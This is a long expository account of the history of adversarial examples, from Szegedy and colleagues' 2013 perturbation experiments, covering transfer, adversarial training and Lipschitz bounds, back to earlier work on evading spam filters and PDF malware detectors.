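The search can also start from the image (0.6, 0.4), which the classifier labels A, and look for the smallest change that brings it to the boundary with B. That change is (−0.031, 0.046), which is the same picture of a B at about 15% of its strength, added to the original image. When the search starts from a blank image, the researcher sees only the pattern, and if it doesn't look like a B, the obvious conclusion is that the visualisation method needs work. If the starting point is a photograph, the result still looks like that photograph, so the researcher notices that the network's answer is wrong.

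Requiring images to look natural changes the result again. Neighbouring pixels in natural images have similar values, so an extreme version of this requirement is that the two pixels be equal. The best picture of a B is then (0.05, 0.05), with no contrast between the pixels. If a change to the original image must also be the same at both pixels, the smallest one that reaches the boundary is (0.2, 0.2), which is about five times as long as before. The classifier is still as easy to fool, but the constraint excludes the small changes that fool it and leaves only changes that a person could see. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so a visualisation and a perturbation will not match as closely as they do here, but a penalty on unnatural images works against small, noisy perturbations in the same way.

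The two groups missed the effect for somewhat different reasons, though "missed" may be unfair, since neither was testing how easily a network goes wrong. Simonyan and colleagues penalised only the size of the image and did not require natural statistics. The effect stayed out of their visualisations mainly because they started from a blank image, which belongs to no class and so cannot be misclassified. Mordvintsev and colleagues added a constraint that suppressed the noise. They were working eighteen months after the 2013 paper, so the effect was already known, but their post shows how the same behaviour can seem like a technical nuisance when the aim is a good picture.

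When restricted to images that look fairly natural, the method gave the kind of answer Szegedy had reportedly hoped for. Mordvintsev and colleagues used it to generate pictures of dumbbells from one of their networks, and the pictures included muscular arms. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. The arms were easy to see, and they showed that the network had learned to associate arms with dumbbells. But the pictures showed only which fairly natural images the network scored highly as dumbbells. Szegedy's search had no such restriction, and it found that changes much smaller than adding an arm could change a network's classification.

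Grosse's slides for a University of Toronto course, *CSC321 Lecture 22*, introduce adversarial examples through image gradients. The slides list the course's earlier uses of gradients with respect to an image, including visualising units and the Google group's pictures, and note that the gradient for an output unit is hard to interpret. They then use the same kind of gradient to make the network misclassify an image. Anyone who had looked at such a gradient before 2013 had seen the noisy pattern, but would not have known how strongly the network responds to it without adding a little of it to the photograph and classifying the result.

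Searches of this kind were possible long before 2011. Around 1990, Kindermann and Linden worked on inverting neural networks by gradient descent, holding the weights fixed and changing the input until the output reached a chosen target. In principle, someone could have started this procedure from a correctly classified digit and measured how much the digit had to change. Network inversion is therefore a precursor in method, but it is not evidence that anyone at the time had noticed how small the change could be.

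### From "blind spots" to "adversarial examples"

Szegedy's group wanted to see what networks had learned, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he set out to test their robustness or security. When the Scale AI interviewer remarked that the paper seemed to present a curiosity, whereas people now discuss adversarial examples mainly in the context of safety, Szegedy answered with the story of the drawer. Biggio and Roli contrast his group's aim with that of their own group, which had an attacker in mind from the beginning because it wanted to know how one could get past a spam or malware detector.

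Still, the aim of the first search does not show how Szegedy interpreted its result. "Blind spots" describes a defect. If he and his manager were planning a paper under that title in 2012, they already saw the examples as a failure of the network rather than a disappointing visualisation. Their focus had therefore moved from interpretation to robustness before the joint paper existed and before Goodfellow gave the examples their present name.

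Goodfellow says that he coined "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. Szegedy's remark that he would have used those words as the title of his own paper must be partly hindsight, since he had planned a different title. Unlike "blind spot", which describes a property of the network whether or not anyone exploits it, the new name implies an opponent. In the 2013 experiments the only opponents were the researchers, who had full access to the network and simply wanted to find out what it would do. The name nevertheless made the result sound like a security problem, and it brought the paper closer to research on hostile inputs, which had begun about ten years earlier.

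The meaning of "adversarial example" has since moved away from the experiment that led to the term. Goodfellow notes that the field has no agreed definition. He now prefers one that he and his co-authors developed for a 2017 OpenAI blog post, which defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model go wrong. This definition doesn't require a small change, or even an original image to change. It also judges mistakes against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for optical illusions too. It includes failed attempts because, if only successful ones counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two models.

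Biggio and Roli also object, on security grounds, to the requirement that perturbations be small. The smallest change that flips the answer leaves the input at the boundary between two classes, where the network is barely wrong. This is useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker will make as large a change as circumstances allow to make the classifier confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli trace the insistence on minimal changes to the 2013 examples, which happened to come from a study of networks' instability rather than their security.

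By 2024 the paper's public reputation had little to do with its origin in the study of what networks learn. ICLR (2024) made it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, praising it for showing that networks are vulnerable to almost imperceptible changes and for helping to start research on attacks and defences, but not mentioning the units. Goodfellow's favourite illustration is a picture he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could tag only as "material". Szegedy had made tiny changes to photographs, whereas Goodfellow altered no pixels, but he counts the picture as an adversarial example because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model.

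## The perturbation experiments in the 2013 paper

The main result of the 2013 paper is that deep networks violate what Szegedy and colleagues call the smoothness assumption, the expectation that networks withstand tiny changes to their inputs. Formally, for an input x and some small radius ε, the network should still give the correct class a high probability at x + r whenever ‖r‖ < ε. Kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that label an input by its similarity to training examples, often rely on this assumption. At the time, researchers credited deep networks with a special ability to generalise across inputs far apart in pixel space, such as photographs of a car from the front and from behind, and hardly anyone worried about inputs very close together.

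Taken literally, the assumption almost always holds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the class scores of a standard image network change continuously with the pixels. Only the label changes abruptly, as it must in any classifier at the boundary between two classes. So if one class scores higher than all the others for an image, the label stays the same within some radius of that image. The experiments showed that this radius can be smaller than the smallest change a person would notice. The 2013 paper's abstract is imprecise when it calls the networks "fairly discontinuous".

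### Searching for the smallest change

To find out how close the nearest mistake is, Szegedy and colleagues posed an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f is the classifier and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still an image.

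A computer can't solve this directly by following gradients, because the label stays constant until it suddenly changes and so gives no hint of which way to go. The team therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss, which varies smoothly:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is calculated for the wrong label l, so lowering it makes the network more confident in that label. The constant c sets how heavily the procedure penalizes changes to the image.

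1. Choose an image and a wrong label, and hold the network's weights fixed.
2. Pick a value of c and minimise the sum by adjusting the pixels.
3. Check whether the network now gives the wrong label.
4. Change c and repeat, until the perturbation only just succeeds.

For the second step they used box-constrained L-BFGS. This algorithm uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. It also keeps every pixel within its permitted range. Such methods usually need too much computation to train large networks. Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that the methods are practical here because the search adjusts only the pixels. In their own experiments, it adjusted 784 numbers for a digit and 146,523 for a photograph, while the largest networks of the time had hundreds of millions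 of weights.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.2, shows what c does. It labels the image (0.6, 0.4) as A, and the nearest point on the boundary with B is 0.0555 away. At c = 2, distortion is penalized so heavily that the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. At c = 1.9, the image moves 0.026 towards the boundary and remains an A. At c = 1.8, it moves 0.056 and just becomes a B. At c = 1.5, it also becomes a B but moves 0.15, almost three times as far as necessary.

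The smallest successful perturbation thus comes from the *largest* c that works. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, which must be a slip, since a c close to zero would allow almost unlimited distortion. Tabacof and Valle avoid the problem by putting the constant in front of the loss. They double it until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest value that fails and the lowest that succeeds.

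This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a network's loss has many valleys, and the search may stop in one that isn't the lowest. The published distortions are therefore upper limits on the smallest distortion needed, and closer adversarial examples may exist.

### Photographs and digits

The search succeeded on every image the team tried, for all the networks they studied. The best-known results come from AlexNet. The paper shows a few randomly chosen photographs, each beside its altered copy and the difference between them, magnified ten times. AlexNet classified every altered copy as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. The car detector built on QuocNet stopped recognising cars in the altered pictures.

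Sixty-four photographs is a small sample, but Tabacof and Valle got a similar figure when they repeated the search on OverFeat, another successful ImageNet network. Across 125 combinations of photograph and wrong label, the distortions had a standard deviation of 1.9 steps.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues attacked six classifiers and measured the average distortion needed to make each one misclassify every digit. For the two networks with two hidden layers, it was 0.058 and 0.065, or 15 to 17 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. That is about ten times as much per pixel as on the photographs. But the photographs' perturbations have a greater Euclidean length, about 2.5 compared with 1.7 for the digits, because a photograph of AlexNet's input size has almost 200 times as many pixel values. They are spread too thinly across those values to be noticed.

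The paper describes the altered images for all its networks as visually hard to distinguish from the originals. This description fits the photographs but overstates the similarity for the digits. Tabacof and Valle found the distortions on digits larger and more visible, and Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the digit distortions that fool linear classifiers very perceptible. The altered digits are still easy to read, though, so the classifiers' answers are mistakes.

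The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, since random noise of the same size has almost no effect. When the researchers added Gaussian noise of size 0.06 to the test digits, three small networks misclassified 2.2 to 2.6% of them, compared with 2.0 to 2.1% without noise. Even at size 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, a network got 51% right. Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* gives the size of the noise in that last test as 0.1, but the paper's tables show much lower error rates at 0.1.

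Three of the six MNIST classifiers were linear, with no hidden layers, and the search found adversarial examples for them too. They differed in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. Fooling the one with the weakest penalty took an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the networks with hidden layers. The strongest penalty raised this to 0.14, but that classifier misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. These results did not fit well with the paper's focus on deep networks, and a year later two of its authors explained adversarial examples mainly by linearity.

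### Transfer between networks

According to the abstract, the perturbations are "not a random artifact of learning", because a perturbation made for one network can cause errors in another. Errors shared by separately trained networks need a more general cause than the accidents of one training run. The evidence comes from two experiments on MNIST.

In the first experiment, Szegedy and colleagues perturbed training digits to fool one of the six classifiers and tested the other five on them. Some of these classifiers make many mistakes even on unaltered digits, so their error rates need to be compared with a baseline. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the digits perturbed to fool the network with layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits, so its error rate isn't evidence that the perturbations transferred.

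The two networks with hidden layers give a cleaner test because both classified every training digit correctly, even with Gaussian noise of size 0.1. Perturbations made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network on 20.3% of digits, while those made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network on 6.6%. Perturbations made for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fooled both networks on almost half the digits. These were more than twice as large as the others, but size alone doesn't explain their success, because Gaussian noise of size 0.3 fooled the two networks only 4 to 5% of the time.

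All six classifiers had trained on the same digits, so they might have learned the same peculiarities of that sample. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. Networks A and B trained on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. This time the researchers perturbed test digits, which none of the networks had trained on. They also repeated the test with each perturbation rescaled to a size of 0.1. The table gives the share of digits that each network misclassified.

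| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Smallest perturbation for A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest perturbation for B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest perturbation for C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Perturbation for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
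| Perturbation for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Perturbation for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

The smallest perturbations made for A caused C to misclassify only 5.9% of digits, and C already misclassified 2.1% of them unaltered. These error rates support the abstract's claim that a perturbation "can cause" another network to err. The stronger claim in the body of the paper, that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples transfer to networks trained on other data, is an overstatement for the smallest perturbations.

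However, the smallest perturbation is the least likely to transfer. It moves the image just across A's boundary, so C will still be right if its own boundary is slightly further away. Enlarging A's perturbations from 0.062 to 0.1 raised C's error to 43%, while noise of the same size left it at 2.7%. Enlarged perturbations made for B fooled C on 22% of digits, even though the two networks differed in design and training data. This is much better evidence that the networks share a weakness.

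These percentages may come from a small sample of digits. Nearly all the transfer rates for the smallest perturbations match a whole number of digits out of 256: 5.9% is 15 digits, 8.2% is 21 and 26.2% is 67. This pattern would be unlikely if the team had used all 10,000 test digits. With a sample of 256, the 5.9% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The excess over noise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The jump to 43% is far too large to be sampling error.

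The experiments were also narrow in other ways. The two halves of MNIST come from the same writers and the same scanning process, so the "disjoint training sets" are different samples from one source. The team had no MNIST results for convolutional networks and published no transfer rates for AlexNet. The experiments showed that transfer occurs among small digit classifiers, but left open whether it would be common among networks that recognise photographs.

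### A first attempt at training on the mistakes

If networks share these errors, they might also learn from them. Computer-vision researchers already used hard-negative mining, which means collecting the examples a model gets wrong and training it further on them. They also routinely trained on copies of images that had been shifted or distorted in other ways, but they chose these distortions in advance, without regard to which ones were difficult for the network. Szegedy and colleagues proposed using their search to find difficult cases during training.

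They tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. During training, they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool with the ordinary digits. The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reached about 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. On 10,000 test digits, the network made at least 40 fewer mistakes than with weight decay, but possibly only ten fewer than with dropout, which is within the margin of error.

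Unexpectedly, the method helped only when the researchers also perturbed the activations of each hidden layer and used them to train the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed much more useful than perturbing the pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did not find this to be true in general. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose activations have a maximum. In networks with unbounded activations, the activations became so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, and it was usually better to perturb the input.

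The reported gain was on ordinary digits. The paper doesn't report how hard the retrained network was to fool, a question researchers later took up in work on adversarial training. Shalizi suspected that the training might only move the adversarial examples around. The L-BFGS search was also slow, which Goodfellow and colleagues give as one reason nobody had shown a benefit beyond dropout on a leading benchmark.

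### How much a network can amplify a change

The paper also looks for the source of the instability in the weights. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖, for every x and r,

and L is the smallest number for which this is true. The score of the two-pixel classifier can change by at most √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 times the length of the perturbation, so its L is 3.6.

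If a network's first layer can at most double a change and its second can at most triple it, the two together can make it at most six times as large. Multiplying the layers' bounds therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product is about 790,000.

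We can conclude little from this enormous number, because the real constant may be far smaller. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Yet the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is accurate only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. The product also leaves out the effect of the function max(0, z), which tends to bring activation vectors closer together.

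Later measurements on AlexNet's convolutional layers show how wide the gap can be. For a different trained copy of the network, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) puts the product at about 2,510. The steepest slope found near any of 500 photographs was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the output never changed by more than 0.0073 times the distance between the two. The output can evidently change much faster in particular directions close to a photograph than on the way from one photograph to another. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks in general. That paper's bounds for the whole of AlexNet are larger still, at 36 million with one method and 5.5 million with a better one.

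A small bound, by contrast, would prove that a network is safe from small perturbations. Suppose L is 1 and the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.5. A perturbation of length d can move the list of scores by at most d. The lead shrinks most when the winner's score falls and the runner-up's rises by equal amounts, which narrows it by at most √2 × d. So no perturbation shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can change the answer. In general, the safe radius is the lead divided by L√2. With an L of 790,000, even a lead of 10 guarantees safety only within about 0.000009. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet were about 2.5 long, so the bound neither rules out much smaller adversarial examples nor implies that any exist at that distance.

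Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not imply that they exist. Brau and colleagues nevertheless treat the large bounds as a preliminary explanation of the effect, which overstates what the bounds show. Shalizi found the argument unpersuasive because the Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, whereas adversarial examples occur near particular images.

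The bound was more useful as a guide to building networks. The 2013 paper suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Researchers later designed layers whose constant can't exceed 1, and trained networks of these layers to give the correct class a large lead, since a small L is of little use if the classes' scores are almost equal. For years, most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they increased by up to 8% the share of images that such a network provably classifies correctly under any perturbation within a radius of 1. The approach doesn't carry over easily to language models, because their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

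### Rare but dense

Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for how a network can do so well on new images and yet misclassify images very close to each of them. Adversarial examples may have an extremely low probability, and so almost never turn up in a test set, but still be "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close, but a number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction.

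Tanay and Griffin turn the comparison into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It labels every irrational number correctly and every fraction incorrectly. It would never make a mistake on randomly chosen test numbers, even though every number has mislabelled neighbours arbitrarily close to it. Martin Azizyan made the same point at Shalizi's talk when he said that a network could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its average error. The analogy shows that a network can have high test accuracy and still make errors close to every test image.

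The idea that adversarial examples are dense conflicts with the paper's own results if it is meant to describe real networks. Dense means that every region, however small, contains an adversarial example. But AlexNet's Lipschitz bound is finite, so every image whose top class scores strictly higher than the others is surrounded by a region that contains none. That region may be extremely small, as in the example above, so adversarial examples can still be close to nearly every image without being dense.

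The errors also don't behave like isolated points. When the MNIST perturbations were enlarged to 0.1, the network they were made for still misclassified every image. If the errors occupied tiny pockets, the enlarged perturbations should often have carried the images out the other side. Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding noise to adversarial images. To escape the wrong class completely, they needed noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the error. The wrong answers were still less stable than the right ones around the original images, so the regions are not equally large. Goodfellow and colleagues followed one direction away from a digit and found that the wrong answers continued over a wide stretch. They also noted that tiny pockets would make transfer hard to explain, since networks trained on different data would need to have them in the same places.

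Linear classifiers are perhaps the clearest counterexample. A linear classifier's boundary between two classes is flat, so it has no pockets, yet the same search fooled it. Random noise can fail here even if adversarial examples are common. The boundary was on average about 1.7 from a digit. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 has a total length of about 2.8, which is enough to reach the boundary, but it spreads over 784 dimensions and typically moves the digit only 0.1 in any one direction. It therefore almost never crosses the boundary, however large the region of wrong answers on the other side.

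In Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation, real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but lie so close to it that a short step in the right direction crosses the boundary. David Choi, another member of Shalizi's audience, wondered whether this closeness was typical of high dimensions, where most of the volume of any solid lies near its surface. In a ball of 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume is in the outer 1% of the radius. Real images are not spread evenly through such a volume, so the figure is suggestive at best.

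One later result partly favours the original picture. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than a hundred different photographs, cause each one to be classified as a separately chosen wrong class. A simple model uses the number of photographs that one perturbation could handle to estimate that there are something like 10¹⁰⁰ distinct class regions around each image. This estimate fits a space full of pockets, but it doesn't show that the regions are small, because large regions can be just as numerous in high dimensions. For example, cutting a space of at least 333 dimensions in half along each of 333 perpendicular directions produces more than 10¹⁰⁰ pieces, all of which extend to infinity.

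## Spam filters and malware detectors: what earlier work knew and did not expect

The search that fooled AlexNet also fooled linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. This would not have surprised researchers who worked on spam filters. They had known since 2004 that anyone who knows a linear filter's weights can get past it with a few well-chosen changes. By 2013 they had their own workshops, a classification of attacks, and a search method much like Szegedy's.

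Ordinary testing assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as past ones. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued that this assumption fails in spam filtering, fraud detection and similar work, because the people producing the inputs react to the classifier. Once a filter blocks certain words, spammers break them up with punctuation or add innocent ones, and the filter's measured accuracy no longer applies.

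### How a few words defeat a linear filter

The standard spam filter of the time was naive Bayes. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. If "pills" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, its weight is ln 8, or about 2.1. If "attached" occurs in 1% of spam and 3% of legitimate messages, its weight is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

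The threshold depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. In one of Dalvi and colleagues' settings, a correct decision earns 1 point, a missed spam message loses 1, and a blocked legitimate message loses 10. Blocking a message then scores better on average only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the threshold is ln 5.5, or about 1.7.

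Suppose a message contains "cheap" (1.4), "pills" (2.1) and "click" (0.9). It scores 4.4, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "attached" (−1.1), "meeting" (−0.9) and "Thursday" (−0.8). The score falls to 1.6 and the filter lets the message through, even though it still advertises cheap pills.

Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game. Every change to a message has a cost, every spam message that gets through earns the spammer a fixed sum, and the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the filter's score below the threshold. When costs differ, finding that set is a hard combinatorial problem, for which they found a fast approximation. When every added word costs the same, the spammer starts with the words that lower the score most. They tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. The filter missed 94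 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, which keeps the message the same length, the filter missed 408.

They also built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message that looks legitimate, it estimates how likely a spammer would have been to produce it as a disguise. This brought the number of missed messages back down to 93. But the defence assumes that the spammer doesn't know about it. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance in the word-adding game kept swinging between two levels. Once spammers overused a word, it stopped being evidence that a message was legitimate, so they dropped it. After a round of disuse, it became evidence of legitimacy again.

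The attack also assumed that the spammer knows every weight. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, and in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) they measured how well a spammer could do without that knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum-entropy filter is also linear, but it adjusts its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

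A spammer who can't send test messages has to guess which words will get a message past the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers already padded their messages with random words and the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. Words common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better.

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better still by testing which messages get through. The spammer starts with one accepted message and one blocked message, then changes the accepted one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. This produces two messages that differ by a single word, one accepted and one barely blocked. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the barely blocked message. If the message gets through, the added word must have a negative weight. A longer version of this procedure also ranks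 the good words by strength. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (about 3,100 test messages) | 20 (about 4,300) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (about 62,000) | 9 (about 69,000) |

The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam in ordinary use, but nine words were enough to defeat it. It had put very large weights on some words, so a spammer who found them needed only a few. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100% more words. In the example above, the spammer would need eleven words instead of three if no innocent word had a weight below −0.25. Lowd and Meek expected that an even stronger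 preference for small weights would reduce accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifiers showed a similar tradeoff, as the strongest weight decay made them harder to fool but worse at reading digits.

Retraining on the attacked messages also helped. Adding up to 100 words from the first list had let through 99.8% of the spam that the maximum-entropy filter previously blocked. After retraining, the filter blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. However, Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filter only against the word lists it had trained on, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

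### Kinds of attack and worst cases

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues asked what the spammers' tricks implied for learning systems in general. According to Biggio and Roli, the paper sorted attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, now called poisoning, or only with the inputs to a finished classifier, now called evasion. The scheme that grew out of this also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack gets particular inputs past a system that otherwise works normally, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Adversarial examples, which were named in 2013, fit into this scheme as evasion attacks on integrity.

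Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis came even closer in the same year, in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They trained classifiers to withstand the worst-case deletion of a fixed number of features. If an input's score of 4 is the sum of three contributions, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, deleting the most important feature lowers it to 1. If the contributions are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, the score falls only to 2.6. Training against the worst deletion therefore favours classifiers that rely more evenly on many features.

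Globerson and Roweis used pairs of MNIST digits as one of their tests, so researchers were already protecting image classifiers against worst-case changes to pixels in 2006. But deleting a feature meant setting a pixel to zero, whatever its value was, and the limit was on the number of deleted pixels. A search for the worst ten pixels to delete would not find a change of two or three brightness levels to every pixel in the image.

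### The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safe

By about 2010, the weakness of linear classifiers was well known, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would resist attack. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) seemed to confirm that hope in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. They built a detector that recognises malicious PDF files by their internal structure, tested it on about 600,000 files, and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious files.

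The detector was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. With an RBF kernel, it scores a new file by comparing it with training files:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is the importance of that file, and γ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. No feature has a fixed weight in this formula, so an attacker can't simply list the good ones. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for the result, but they suspected that "the robustness of the RBF classifier must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation", which they thought was hard to invert.

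Biggio and Roli consider this a mistake in testing. The attack was designed for linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one shows only that it was the wrong attack to use. They recall reading the paper and asking what would happen if someone designed an attack for the nonlinear classifier. An attacker can use the gradient of g to find the direction in which the score falls fastest from the file's current position, without inverting the transformation. For the RBF formula, that direction leads away from nearby malicious files and towards nearby legitimate ones.

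### Gradient descent on the classifier's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) carried out this idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Šrndić and Laskov were among the eight authors, so they helped refute their own conjecture within the year.

The attack starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the x that

minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The score g is positive for samples the classifier considers malicious and negative for those it considers legitimate. The distance d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample, and d_max is the largest change allowed. The attacker minimises g while keeping d within d_max. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the wrong answer and minimised the size of the change.

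Biggio and colleagues made this choice because a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by moving the threshold slightly. In the spam example, lowering the threshold from 1.7 to 1.5 would catch the message with three added words, which scores 1.6. If the spammer can add five words and the last two have weights of −0.7 and −0.6, the score falls to 0.3, and the message still gets through.

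At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient and moves the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction, then brings it back to the edge of the permitted region if it has gone beyond d_max. It stops when the score no longer improves. Besides distance, the limits can require pixels to stay between black and white, or allow some features only to increase. Where features are whole numbers, the algorithm chooses the permitted neighbour that best matches the gradient. Biggio and colleagues mention L-BFGS, the method used in the 2013 Szegedy paper, as another way to solve the problem.

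Gradient descent can also get stuck. A neural network with a sigmoid output gives a score g between 0 and 1, and its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). At the boundary, where g is 0.5, this factor is 0.25. For a file classified as malicious with a score of 0.9999, it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. The score then hardly changes from one step to the next, and the search stops without making progress. An RBF classifier has a similar problem far from all its training files, where every term in its sum is close to zero.

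To get around this, Biggio and colleagues added a second term that rewards the sample for resembling known legitimate ones:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate samples. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how near x must be to count as close, and λ sets how much weight the resemblance gets. They called this the mimicry term. It gives the search a direction to follow where g is flat, but the route is less direct and may need more changes to x.

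All this requires the attacker to know g. For an attacker who doesn't, they proposed training a surrogate classifier on similar data, labeled if possible with the target system's outputs. The attacker then runs the search against the surrogate and sends the resulting sample to the real system.

Biggio and colleagues set out to attack classifiers, but they say that Polina Golland's work at MIT on interpreting them inspired their use of gradient descent. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland (2001) wanted to find out what a trained classifier had learned about the difference between two groups, a question that came from the statistical analysis of shapes. For each input, Golland computed the direction that moves it towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. By Goodfellow's account, Szegedy's first search had much the same purpose, so the two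 discoveries have more in common than the usual contrast between them suggests.

### Results on PDF files and digits

PDF files suit this kind of attack because the format allows new versions of a document to sit on top of old ones. Removing an object may break the file, but adding one is easy. Biggio and colleagues represented each file by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords, and allowed the attacker only to increase these counts, by at most 50 in total. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each detector to flag no more than 0.5% of legitimate files.

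Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past the linear SVM. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until that keyword reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. An attacker can raise the counts of other useful keywords by inserting comments or blank pages.

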